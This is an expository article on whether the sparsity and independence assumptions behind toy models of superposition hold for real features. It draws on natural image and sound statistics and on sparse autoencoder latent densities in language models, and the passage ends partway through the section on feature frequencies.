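# Do Real Features Fit the Sparsity Assumptions of Superposition?

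## What do the toy models assume about features?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals, superposition is a possible explanation for why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The explanation depends on each input having only a few of the properties it could have.

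A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one per layer. The numbers in each vector are the network's activations at that layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has one running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

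A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at some position in an image or the fact that a token refers to a particular famous person. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's value. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. In superposition, the network uses these extra directions to represent more than *d* features. Because the directions overlap, a reading along one of them also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference.

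Nobody has a list of a large model's features, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the model uses. Activation density is the fraction of tokens on which a feature or latent is active, and L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

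### Anthropic's toy model

Much of the theory goes back to one small experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether a network can squeeze a long list of feature values into a shorter vector and then get the list back. The input $x$ holds $n$ numbers, one per feature, and stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature. The toy model compresses it and tries to restore it:

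$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The vector $h$ has only $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and the column $W_i$ is the direction assigned to feature $i$ in this smaller space. The decoder uses the transpose of $W$, so it reads each feature along the same direction the encoder wrote it. The explanatory blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that this would restore the input perfectly if the directions could all be orthogonal. The bias $b$ supplies an average value as a guess for any feature the model leaves out. When $b$ is negative, it also pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU removes them by replacing negative numbers with zero.

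Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that makes mistakes on some features costlier than on others:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The inputs are synthetic. Each feature $x_i$ is exactly zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. A feature's activation density is therefore $1-S$. A feature is either active or inactive, but an active feature can have any strength in that interval.

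With the ReLU and sparse enough features, the model learns overlapping directions for more than $d$ features. Without the ReLU, the model is linear and keeps only the $d$ most important features, however sparse the features are, much as principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions of greatest variance.

### Stated assumptions and built-in ones

Elhage and colleagues state three assumptions about real features. The first is that features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They also cite classical work on the statistics of natural images to support this assumption. The second is that useful features far outnumber neurons. The third is that features differ in importance, since a floppy-ear detector helps a great deal in telling dog breeds apart while another feature might hardly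 help. Little of the theory depends on this third assumption, since they set all importances equal in their experiments on geometry.

The sampling rule brings in further assumptions, and these are easier to miss.

| Built into the sampling | What Elhage and colleagues tried or said instead |
|---|---|
| Each feature occurs independently of the rest | Sets of features that always occur together, and sets in which at most one can occur |
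| All features share one sparsity $S$ | One feature out of five that is rarer or more frequent than the others |
| A feature is a single non-negative number on one direction | Values between −1 and 1, in a variant that computes absolute values; an appendix discusses multidimensional features |
| An inactive feature is exactly zero | No alternative |
| Active values follow a uniform distribution | A footnote calls the choice "arbitrary" and names exponential and power-law distributions as equally natural |

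Using the same $S$ for every feature is a convenience, since the formal set-up gives each feature its own $S_i$. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition in real networks is almost certainly non-uniform, and tests the effect of non-uniformity with five features in two dimensions. When the features have equal importance and 5% density, their directions form a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes more frequent, the other directions move away from it. If it becomes rarer, they move toward it, until at some point the model stops representing it and the other four features form two pairs of opposite directions.

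Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, ran the same kind of model with 10,000 features whose frequencies fall off as a power law. Frequent features again took up more of the space, and rare ones were the last to get a direction. Total error was lower than with equal frequencies, but the model needed more width to represent every feature. Moderately unequal densities therefore change the theory's predictions without invalidating it, at least while features stay independent. Correlations are a more serious problem. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occur together tend towards orthogonal directions, and features that never occur together tend to overlap.

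All the toy models in this line assume that inactive features are exactly zero. The theory's calculations depend on this assumption because they start by counting active features.

### Why sparsity pays

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. The features are binary, and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The model stores them in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$, and recovers the first with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both outputs are correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and both outputs are zero. This gives a squared error of 2 with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the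 other gives an expected error of $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is fifty times smaller.

The baseline in that comparison is a little weak, as noted in the survey, because guessing the mean of the dropped feature would do better than guessing zero. The loss from dropping the feature is then $p(1-p)$, and the sharing scheme as described has a lower loss only when $p$ is below one third. Either way, the requirement is mild. The decoder matters more, because even the best *linear* readout of $h$ recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become.

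In the example, the benefit of representing a feature is proportional to $p$, while the damage is proportional to $p^2$ because it occurs only when two features fire at once. Guo and colleagues generalize this by taking any arrangement of $d$ features on $d$ orthogonal directions and adding one more feature opposite an existing one. For rare, independent features, the gain always outweighs the loss, so an arrangement without superposition is never the best one. The argument relies on independence because the loss contains the probability that the two features fire together, which equals the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent.

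*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features A and B. Interference is alternating when B is active alone and disturbs the reading of A, and simultaneous when both are active. Toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference, which a nonlinearity can filter out, but avoid simultaneous interference. Simultaneous interference is negligible when features are rare enough and uncorrelated, and impossible when they are mutually exclusive.

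Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion for $n$ features by sorting the inputs according to how many features are active. Write $\ell_k$ for the error summed over all patterns with exactly $k$ active features. Then

$$L = S^n\,\ell_0 + (1-S)\,S^{n-1}\,\ell_1 + \dots + (1-S)^n\,\ell_n$$

As $S$ approaches 1, the terms for no active feature and for one active feature take over. The term $\ell_0$ only penalises positive biases. The interesting one is $\ell_1$, which for an active feature of value 1 becomes

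$$\ell_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The sum on the left shrinks as the model represents more features. The sum on the right is interference, and the ReLU removes every contribution in which $W_j \cdot W_i + b_j$ is negative. When only one feature is active, directions that point away from each other therefore add nothing to the loss from interference, and a slightly negative bias also removes the interference from small positive overlaps. When two or more features are active, their contributions add up, the model also reconstructs the active features inaccurately, and the ReLU and bias remove only some of the interference.

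The table below shows how quickly the balance shifts with five features. The percentages follow from the binomial distribution, and the last column gives the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in two dimensions. The features had unequal importance in every row except the bottom one.

| Density | None active | One active | Two or more active | Learned arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
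| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Two most important features, orthogonal |
| 50% | 3.1% | 15.6% | 81.3% | – |
| 20% | 32.8% | 41.0% | 26.3% | Four features in two opposite pairs, fifth dropped |
| 10% | 59.0% | 32.8% | 8.1% | All five, as a pentagon |
| 5% | 77.4% | 20.4% | 2.3% | All five, as a regular pentagon |

At 5% density, two or more features are active on 2.3% of inputs, so a scheme that fails on those inputs still does well on average. At 50% density, two or more are active on 81% of inputs. Such a failure can lose the input completely. For example, Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Any feature active alone can be recovered exactly, at any strength, but all three at equal strength sum to the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one.

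### Rare features, crowded inputs

With five features, low density means that few are active at once. This stops being true as the number of features grows, because the average number active at once is the density multiplied by the number of features. Ten thousand features at 1% density give an average of 100 active at once. If the features are independent, the count is almost always between 70 and 130, and an input with at most one active feature practically never occurs. The term $\ell_1$, which explains the small model's behavior, then applies to almost no inputs. The argument based on $\ell_1$ keeps $n$ fixed as $S$ approaches 1. Elhage and colleagues offer a partial answer. Trained toy models often sort features into small groups that interfere only among themselves, which makes it less likely that many active features interfere at once.

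The word "sparsity" is used for both quantities, which can be confusing. In the toy model, $S$ describes a single feature. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* defines the sparsity of a feature *set* as the extent to which its members tend not to be active at the same time. Even if every feature in a model is very rare, many of them can be active on the same input.

What crowding costs is easy to estimate. Reading feature $i$ along its unit-length direction $w_i$ gives

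$$w_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

For random directions in $d$ dimensions, each overlap $w_i\cdot w_j$ has mean zero and variance $1/d$. If $k$ other features are active, each with value 1, the variances sum to $k/d$, so the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, that standard deviation is 0.09 for 20 active features and 0.29 for 200.

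Suppose that a later layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 20 active features, an absent feature's reading must be more than five standard deviations above its mean to cause a false alarm, which happens about once in 25 million readings under a Gaussian approximation. With 200 active features, it happens in about 4.5% of readings. If the model has 10,000 features, that is around 440 false alarms per token, compared with 200 features that are actually present. The Gaussian approximation somewhat overestimates these tail probabilities, as Guo and colleagues note of their own calculation, and a well-chosen bias or a better decoder would help, but false alarms would still become more common as more features are active.

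The estimate does not include the total number of features, and closer analysis supports leaving it out. Guo and colleagues derive a variance equal to the number of active features, times their mean squared strength, times an average squared overlap that approaches $1/d$ once features far outnumber dimensions. No arrangement of equal-length vectors can have a smaller average squared overlap in that limit, so random directions are close to optimal. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which builds synthetic data for testing SAEs, concludes that overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, that careful placement gains almost nothing over random placement, and that width matters far more than the feature count. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports typical overlaps of about $\sqrt{1/d}$ among the strongly represented features of a trained toy model with varying feature frequencies.

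The estimate depends on two of the built-in assumptions. The first is that features are uncoordinated, so their contributions cancel. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) limits the view of interference as noise to sparse, weakly correlated features, and describes arrangements in which correlated features reinforce one another instead. The second assumption, which matters just as much, is that inactive features are exactly zero. If 10,000 "inactive" features each had a value of 0.05, they would together add as much variance as 25 fully active ones.

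The required width also depends on how the features are read out and how often the readout must succeed. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that works for *every* combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. Sparse optimisation, a slower procedure that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with $h$, can work with a width of about $k\log(n/k)$. Vompa (2026) shows in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that linear readout needs only about $k\log n$ dimensions if it must succeed with high probability on a given input but may fail on contrived ones. Ignoring constants, going from 20 to 200 active features out of 10,000 multiplies the required width by about six under the $k\log(n/k)$ rule and by about a hundred under the $k^2$ rule. All of these bounds depend much more on $k$ than on how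 rare each feature is.

### How much sparsity superposition needs

For superposition to appear at all, the threshold is low. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, replicated the Anthropic model with 20 dimensions and equal importances, and varied both the sparsity and the ratio of features to dimensions, with three training runs for each combination. The replication scores each feature by its dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues define as

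$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to unit length. The score is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, one half for a member of an opposite pair, and 0 for a feature that the model has dropped. Bal classes features above 0.9 as "dedicated", with these results:

| Density | 2 features per dimension | 4 per dimension | 8 per dimension |
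|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% dedicated | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 20% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With two features per dimension, features usually share dimensions at 70% density. With four or eight, sharing starts at around 40%. (The caption of Bal's table states this relation backwards, but the table's numbers agree with the surrounding text.) By 20% density, no feature has its own dimension in any of the three cases. This is consistent with the two-feature calculation, where sharing became advantageous at a density between one half and one third.

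In the upper rows, where density is high, the "dedicated" share very probably includes features that the model dropped, because 20 dimensions cannot give 160 features a dimension each. Bal's version of the score uses the unscaled $W_i$ in the denominator, so it is near 1 even for a feature whose direction has almost vanished, as one of the preprint's examples shows. This makes the exact position of the threshold less certain than the small error bars suggest. Rows with a density of 20% or less do not have this problem.

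The same quirk affects what Bal describes as a possible third regime. With 160 features at 1% density, every score was about 0.08, low enough to suggest that the model had dropped every feature, but the directions were long (a mean squared length of 1.40) and the reconstruction was good. Multiplying the score by the squared length restores the original definition and gives about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that an even split of 20 dimensions among 160 features would give. This looks like ordinary superposition in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others, the situation that the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate describes.

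Bal's most useful contribution may be a warning about training time. As a control, the replication included a case with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature can have its own dimension and superposition is unnecessary. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features at 5% density and 82% at 1% density still appeared to be in superposition. After 8,000 steps none did, and the error was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions are corrected less often and take longer to learn. In any experiment that compares sparsity levels after a fixed number of steps, unfinished training can therefore look like superposition at the high sparsities most relevant to the theory.

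A model can use superposition well before its features are sparse enough to be recovered accurately. One setting in Bal's grid has 160 features at 20% density, so an input has 32 active features on average, represented in 20 dimensions. No decoder could recover 32 freely varying values from 20 numbers, but the trained model still shares dimensions between features because representing a feature poorly reduces the error more than leaving it out.

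Guo and colleagues identify the stricter requirement, which is the width needed to give every feature a direction. Their model with 10,000 features represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they tried. Below a critical width, however, many features had no meaningful direction, even though all were equally frequent. The critical width grows as $k\log(n/k)$, where $k$ is again the average number of features active at once. Above it, every feature has a direction, and the remaining error is inversely proportional to the width and roughly proportional to $k^2$, so doubling $k$ at a fixed width nearly quadruples the error.

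## Are natural images and sounds sparse and independent?

The image statistics that Elhage and colleagues cite in support of sparse features come from neuroscience. Many neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, respond to an edge or bar at a particular position, orientation and scale. From the 1980s on, several neuroscientists tried to explain these neurons, called simple cells, by the statistics of the images that animals see. Their measurements are good evidence that natural signals are sparse, although in a weaker sense than the toy models assume. The measurements give much less support for independence.

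### Filter responses and kurtosis

A filter is a small pattern of weights. Its response at one place in an image is the weighted sum of the pixels there. This is a linear readout like $w_i\cdot h$, with pixels in place of activations.

*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) compared codes built from filters of different bandwidths. A filter's bandwidth is the range of spatial frequencies (from coarse to fine detail) that it responds to, measured in octaves, or doublings of frequency. Broadband filters can be smaller than narrow-band ones. Every code had about as many responses as the image had pixels, so no code could gain an advantage from extra filters. For each code, Field ranked the responses to an image by size and calculated how much of the total variance the largest 1%, 5% or 20% carried.

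Sparsity depends on both the image and the code, as two artificial images show. The first consisted of scattered points, each pixel lit with probability 0.01, so it was sparse in pixels but dense in sine waves. With filters one octave wide, the top 1% of responses carried about 20% of the variance and the top 2% about 35%, and broader filters concentrated the variance further. The second image was a sum of ten sine-wave gratings, and the narrowest filters concentrated its variance most.

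Field then analysed six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece. With one possible exception, a few responses carried the most variance when the bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which is also typical of simple cells. Field was careful to say that six photographs prove nothing. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, extended the work to 55 calibrated scenes and used kurtosis as the measure. For a response $r$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess kurtosis is

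$$\kappa = \frac{E[(r-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

The subtraction makes $\kappa$ zero for a Gaussian. A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian, has a positive $\kappa$ and usually a sharp peak near zero. Across the 55 scenes, kurtosis was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

The 1987 photographs are also relevant to the toy models' assumption that all features are equally rare. The power in a natural image falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, so the outputs of filters with equal bandwidths in octaves all have about the same variance. Field concluded that, on average, each filter is as likely to be active as any other. This is fairly close to a single shared sparsity $S$, but it depends on matching the filters to the spectrum. PCA on the same kind of image instead puts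 most of the variance into a few low-frequency components.

### Learning a sparse code

Field chose the filters by hand. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, instead learned them from the images. They described each image patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, called basis functions, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from patch to patch. A network's activations have the same form in the simplest account of features, with directions in place of the patterns. The algorithm minimises

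$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Bigl[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Bigr]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $S$ is a penalty function, unrelated to the toy models' sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, with similar results. For the same total energy, each penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in fewer coefficients. For example, two coefficients of 1 have the same energy as a single coefficient of 1.41, but under $\log(1+x^2)$ the penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single coefficient. For each patch, the algorithm first searches for the best coefficients with the basis functions fixed, then adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the remaining error.

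They trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the functions became small oriented edges or bars at various scales, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to. The excess kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7.0 for random basis functions, and the remaining error was 10% of the image variance.

The comparison with random functions matters because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the basis functions are. As Olshausen and Field point out, this alone gives the random functions a positive kurtosis. The evidence about images is the gap between 7.0 and 20, since both figures come from the same penalty at the same strength.

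Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from sparse pixels, gratings or overlapping edge-like patterns, and it recovered the components. This shows that the method finds sparse components when they exist, but natural images need not be built that way. Olshausen and Field call the claim that natural images have sparse structure a conjecture. Their follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), defends it in a section headed "Why Sparseness?", on the grounds that a few primitives from a large stock, such as edges and lines, can describe an image.

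"Overcomplete" in that title means having more basis functions than input dimensions, which is the classical counterpart of superposition. The first experiment used fewer functions than the 256 pixels in each patch, although smoothing had left the patches with fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions. The algorithm allows any number of functions.

This method assumes that the coefficients are independent. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) interpret the penalty as describing the distribution of the coefficients before one looks at the image. The penalty $|x|$ corresponds to an exponential distribution on either side of zero, and $\log(1+x^2)$ to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The total penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient, so the corresponding joint distribution is a product, under which the coefficients are independent.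 The algorithm therefore finds the basis functions that work best if the coefficients are independent, whether or not real coefficients are.

### Searching for independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) makes independence the explicit goal. It assumes that an image patch $x$ is a mixture $As$ of unknown independent sources $s$, and looks for a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs $u = Wx$ recover those sources. The outputs are independent if their joint distribution factorises:

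$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \prod_i p(u_i)$$

Independence is a much stronger requirement than zero correlation. Many different matrices remove all correlations from a set of image patches, and PCA provides only one of them. Correlations also miss edges, the most distinctive feature of natural images. An edge arises where sine waves of many frequencies line up, but correlations depend only on the strength of the waves, not on how they line up. PCA therefore gives the same components for natural images as for noise with the same spectrum and no edges. In one demonstration, Olshausen and Field synthesised new images from the statistics of a picture of squiggly lines. Matching the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within a radius of eight pixels did not reproduce the lines, but matching the joint distribution of pixels in three-by-three blocks did.

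Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, ran ICA on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of natural scenes. They obtained localised, oriented filters similar to those from sparse coding, with responses more kurtotic than those of PCA or another decorrelating transform. The similarity to sparse coding is partly expected, because the version of ICA they used is suited to sources with heavy tails. They also warn that an exact ICA solution may not exist. The algorithm returns a full set of filters even then, so obtaining the filters does not show that the components are independent.

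*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998) was the largest of the early studies, with 4,212 images. It used an algorithm that finds filters whose outputs have extreme kurtosis. By the central limit theorem, a mixture of independent signals is closer to a Gaussian than the signals themselves, so a filter that isolates one signal should have an output with extreme kurtosis. The algorithm could have found minima, which would indicate components with unusually few large values, but it found only maxima, which indicate sparse components. This is a stronger result than one from a method that can only find sparse components.

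They say, however, that the components are only as independent as a linear transformation can make them, not completely independent. The components also depend on the scenery. Runs on about 100 consecutive photographs gave clearly different filters for a waterside with grass and reeds than for the inside of a wood. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf infer that a large collection of images needs more components than a single patch has dimensions. This indirectly supports the toy models' assumption that useful features outnumber dimensions. But these results come from patches no more than 18 pixels wide, whereas Elhage and colleagues' examples of features include dog heads.

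### The same methods on sound

In *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, Lewicki (2002) applied ICA to short segments of environmental sounds, animal vocalisations and speech. The filters learned from environmental sounds, such as snapping twigs, were brief, with bandwidths that increased with frequency. The filters learned from animal vocalisations lasted much longer and responded to narrow bands of frequency. Those learned from speech fell in between and resembled the tuning of auditory nerve fibres. Environmental sounds and vocalisations differ in the same way as Field's artificial images of points and gratings. Because a snap is compact in time and a sustained call is compact in frequency, no single set of filters gives the sparsest code for both.

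Cutting sound into fixed segments causes a further problem, since the same click produces different coefficients depending on where in the segment it falls. Smith and Lewicki (2006), in *Efficient auditory coding*, let each pattern begin at any moment:

$$x(t) = \sum_m\sum_i s_i^m\,\phi_m(t-\tau_i^m) + \varepsilon(t)$$

The pattern $\phi_m$ occurs at times $\tau_i^m$ with strengths $s_i^m$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the sound that the code leaves out. To encode a sound, the algorithm finds the pattern and time that match it best, subtracts that pattern's contribution, and repeats until the best remaining match falls below a threshold. The patterns learned from speech had a sharp onset and a gradual decay, again much like the filters physiologists had measured in the auditory nerve of cats.

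This code matches the toy models more closely than any other described so far. At most moments, most patterns have coefficients of exactly zero. However, the zeros come from the stopping rule. With a lower threshold, the algorithm would have kept adding weaker contributions.

### Uncorrelated responses that grow together

The responses of two filters can be uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, when an edge filter has a strong positive response, an edge filter at a neighbouring position is more likely to respond strongly too, though the sign of its response may be no easier to predict. This happens because high-contrast regions produce strong responses in many filters, while a patch of clear sky produces almost none.

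Wainwright and Simoncelli (2000), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, describe this with a simple model. Each response is a Gaussian variable multiplied by a random scale that it shares with its neighbours:

$$x_i = \sqrt{v}\,g_i$$

Here the $g_i$ are Gaussian with variance 1, and the shared variance $v$ changes from place to place. The model accounts for both the heavy tails of each response and the tendency of neighbouring responses to be large together.

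A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent, and that $v$ is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 9.1 with probability 0.1. The average of $v$ is then $0.09 + 0.91 = 1$, so each response has variance 1, and the average of $v^2$ is $0.009 + 8.281 = 8.29$. The two responses are uncorrelated, because the signs of $g_1$ and $g_2$ are unrelated. The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3, which gives

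$$\kappa = 3\,E[v^2]-3 \approx 21.9, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(x_1^2,x_2^2)=\frac{E[v^2]-1}{3E[v^2]-1}=\frac{7.29}{23.87}\approx 0.31$$

The correlation of 0.31 is close to the maximum for this model, which is one third however much the variance fluctuates. The table compares responses that share a variance with responses that each draw their own from the same distribution. "Strong" means more than two standard deviations from zero.

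| | Shared variance | Separate variances |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of each response | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Correlation of the responses | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of their squares | 0.31 | 0 |
| A given response is strong | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Both responses are strong | 2.6% | 0.26% |

Each response on its own has the same distribution in both columns, but the two are strong at the same time ten times as often when they share a variance. The $p^2$ term in the basic argument for superposition would then be too small by a factor of ten.

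The difference grows with the number of responses. If 100 responses share one variance, none is strong on nine inputs out of ten, and about 51 are strong on the remaining one. The average is about five, but hardly any input has five strong responses. Each response is sparse across inputs, while the responses to any single input follow a Gaussian, which is not sparse. Measuring kurtosis one filter at a time cannot reveal this lack of sparsity within an input. Real images are less extreme than this example because contrast varies within each image, and only nearby or similar filters share much of their variance.

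Dividing each response by an estimate of the local variance removes much of the dependence. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, used the rule

$$R_i = \frac{L_i^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}L_j^2}$$

where $L_i$ is the response of a linear filter and the sum runs over its neighbours. They fitted the weights $w_{ij}$ and the constant $\sigma^2$ so that the outputs would be as independent as possible, for natural images and for natural sounds. This operation, called divisive normalisation, made the outputs much more independent and also reproduced several nonlinear properties of neurons in V1 and the auditory nerve. No linear transformation can do the same job, which is why ICA leaves the shared variance in place.

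Normalisation also reduces sparsity. In the worked example, dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ returns $g_1$ and $g_2$, which are independent but Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of zero. Similarly, for real images, Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, divided local deviations in log intensity by their local standard deviation and obtained a nearly Gaussian histogram. Wainwright and Simoncelli found the same for normalised filter responses. For these signals, much of the sparsity and the dependence have the same cause, so removing one largely removes the other.

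### Is it only contrast?

Baddeley (1996) had already made a similar objection in *Searching for filters with "interesting" output distributions*. For filters whose weights sum to zero, he could predict the kurtosis of the responses well from the variation in local variance alone. High kurtosis would then be weak evidence of edges or any other structure that the filter is supposed to detect. Baddeley also found that maximising kurtosis leads to implausible filters. The filter with the highest kurtosis among those he tested took the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and its response had the worst signal-to-noise ratio.

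Suppose, as in the scale mixture, that all pixels in a decorrelated image patch share a single variance $v$. Any filter $w$ of unit length then has the response $w\cdot x = \sqrt{v}\,(w\cdot g)$, where $w\cdot g$ is a standard Gaussian for every $w$. The responses of an edge filter, a checkerboard and a random pattern would therefore all have an excess kurtosis of 21.9.

Varying contrast does not fully explain the kurtosis of real images. Learned basis functions reached a kurtosis of 20 while random ones stayed at 7.0, and contrast alone would be unlikely to produce that difference. It also gives no obvious reason for kurtosis to peak at an intermediate bandwidth, since varying contrast favours small filters, which do not average over it. Baddeley's pixel-difference filter is also less of a problem for sparse coding than for a search for single filters, because a sparse code has to reconstruct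 the whole patch.

The objection does explain one awkward result. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found that their filters matched macaque simple cells in bandwidth, orientation tuning, length and aspect ratio, but clustered near the finest scale the pixel grid allowed, whereas the cells covered many scales. They mention Baddeley's argument as a possible explanation, but note that a different ICA algorithm had given similar results, and suspect that including motion would fix the mismatch. This does not refute his point about scale for still images.

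How much contrast and features are competing explanations depends on the size of the region that shares a variance. If the region is a whole photograph, the variance reflects lighting and haze. If it is a few pixels wide, a high variance means little more than that the spot contains an edge or some texture, which is close to what a feature was supposed to be.

### How little ICA gains

The usual measure of how far a set of responses is from independence is its multi-information, the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

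$$I(u) = \sum_i H(u_i) - H(u_1,\dots,u_n)$$

Multi-information is zero if and only if the responses are independent. Bethge (2006) used it in *Factorial coding of natural images* to compare ICA with PCA and other decorrelating transforms, including a randomly chosen one, on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. The decorrelating transforms differed by 5% or less in multi-information, although their filters look completely different, and the extra gain from ICA was always below 2%. Nearly all the dependence that a linear transformation can remove is ordinary correlation, which any decorrelating transform removes.

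Other estimates of ICA's advantage over PCA had ranged from almost none to more than 100%, so Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) repeated the comparison in *Natural Image Coding in V1* using three criteria, including how many bits a code needs to reach a given reconstruction quality. The advantage was small on all three. They also fitted a spherically symmetric distribution with only two parameters, in which no filter direction is special, as in the single-variance patch above. This distribution described the images significantly better than the full ICA model, which has hundreds of learned filters.

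This is strong evidence against independent components and weaker evidence against sparse ones. ICA's filters capture some real structure, since images are not exactly spherically symmetric. But assuming that everything in a patch shares a contrast is a more accurate simplification than assuming that its edges occur independently.

### Mostly small or exactly zero

The toy models assume hard sparsity, meaning that most values are exactly zero. Natural images and sounds show soft sparsity, in which most values are small and a few are large. Kurtosis cannot be used to distinguish the two. A toy-model feature that is exactly zero 93.3% of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1 has an excess kurtosis of about 22. Each response in the worked example has about the same excess kurtosis but is practically never zero.

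We should expect small values from filters applied to natural signals. Light and sound vary continuously, and a filter also responds a little to an edge whose angle or position is slightly off. Sparse coding suppresses many of these partial matches, because once one coefficient represents an edge, less of it is left for the others to represent. Whether the suppressed coefficients reach exactly zero depends on the penalty. The function $|x|$ has a kink at zero and can hold a coefficient there. The function $\log(1+x^2)$, which Olshausen and Field used for their main result, is flat at zero, so its pull on a coefficient weakens as the coefficient shrinks. Both gave similar basis functions, so exact zeros are apparently not needed to find the structure in the images. Even the artificial "sparse pixels" in their tests followed an exponential distribution and were hardly ever exactly zero.

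If responses are never exactly zero, activation density depends on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. In the worked example, 77% of responses exceed 0.1 in absolute value, 19% exceed 0.5, 7.5% exceed 1 and 5.1% exceed 2. The same signal can therefore count as dense or sparse. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 2 reduces the number of active features by a factor of 15, and interference estimates for superposition depend on that number.

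## How often does each feature of a language model fire?

The toy models usually give every feature the same activation density. To test whether this is true of language models, researchers measure the densities of SAE latents as a stand-in for the features. They run the model on a large sample of text, pass the activations for each token through the SAE, and record the fraction of tokens on which each latent is above zero. Unlike image filters, most latents are exactly zero on most tokens, because the SAE's encoder ends in a ReLU or a similar function.

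There are two usual ways to plot the results. A histogram of log density shows how many latents fall into each range, such as between one token in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A rank-frequency curve sorts the latents from most to least common and plots density against rank, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Linguists have long drawn rank-frequency curves for words. In ordinary text, the word of rank $r$ is roughly $1/r$ times as common as the most common word, a regularity known as Zipf's law. It is a special case, with $a = 1$, of the power law

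$$p_r = C\,r^{-a}$$

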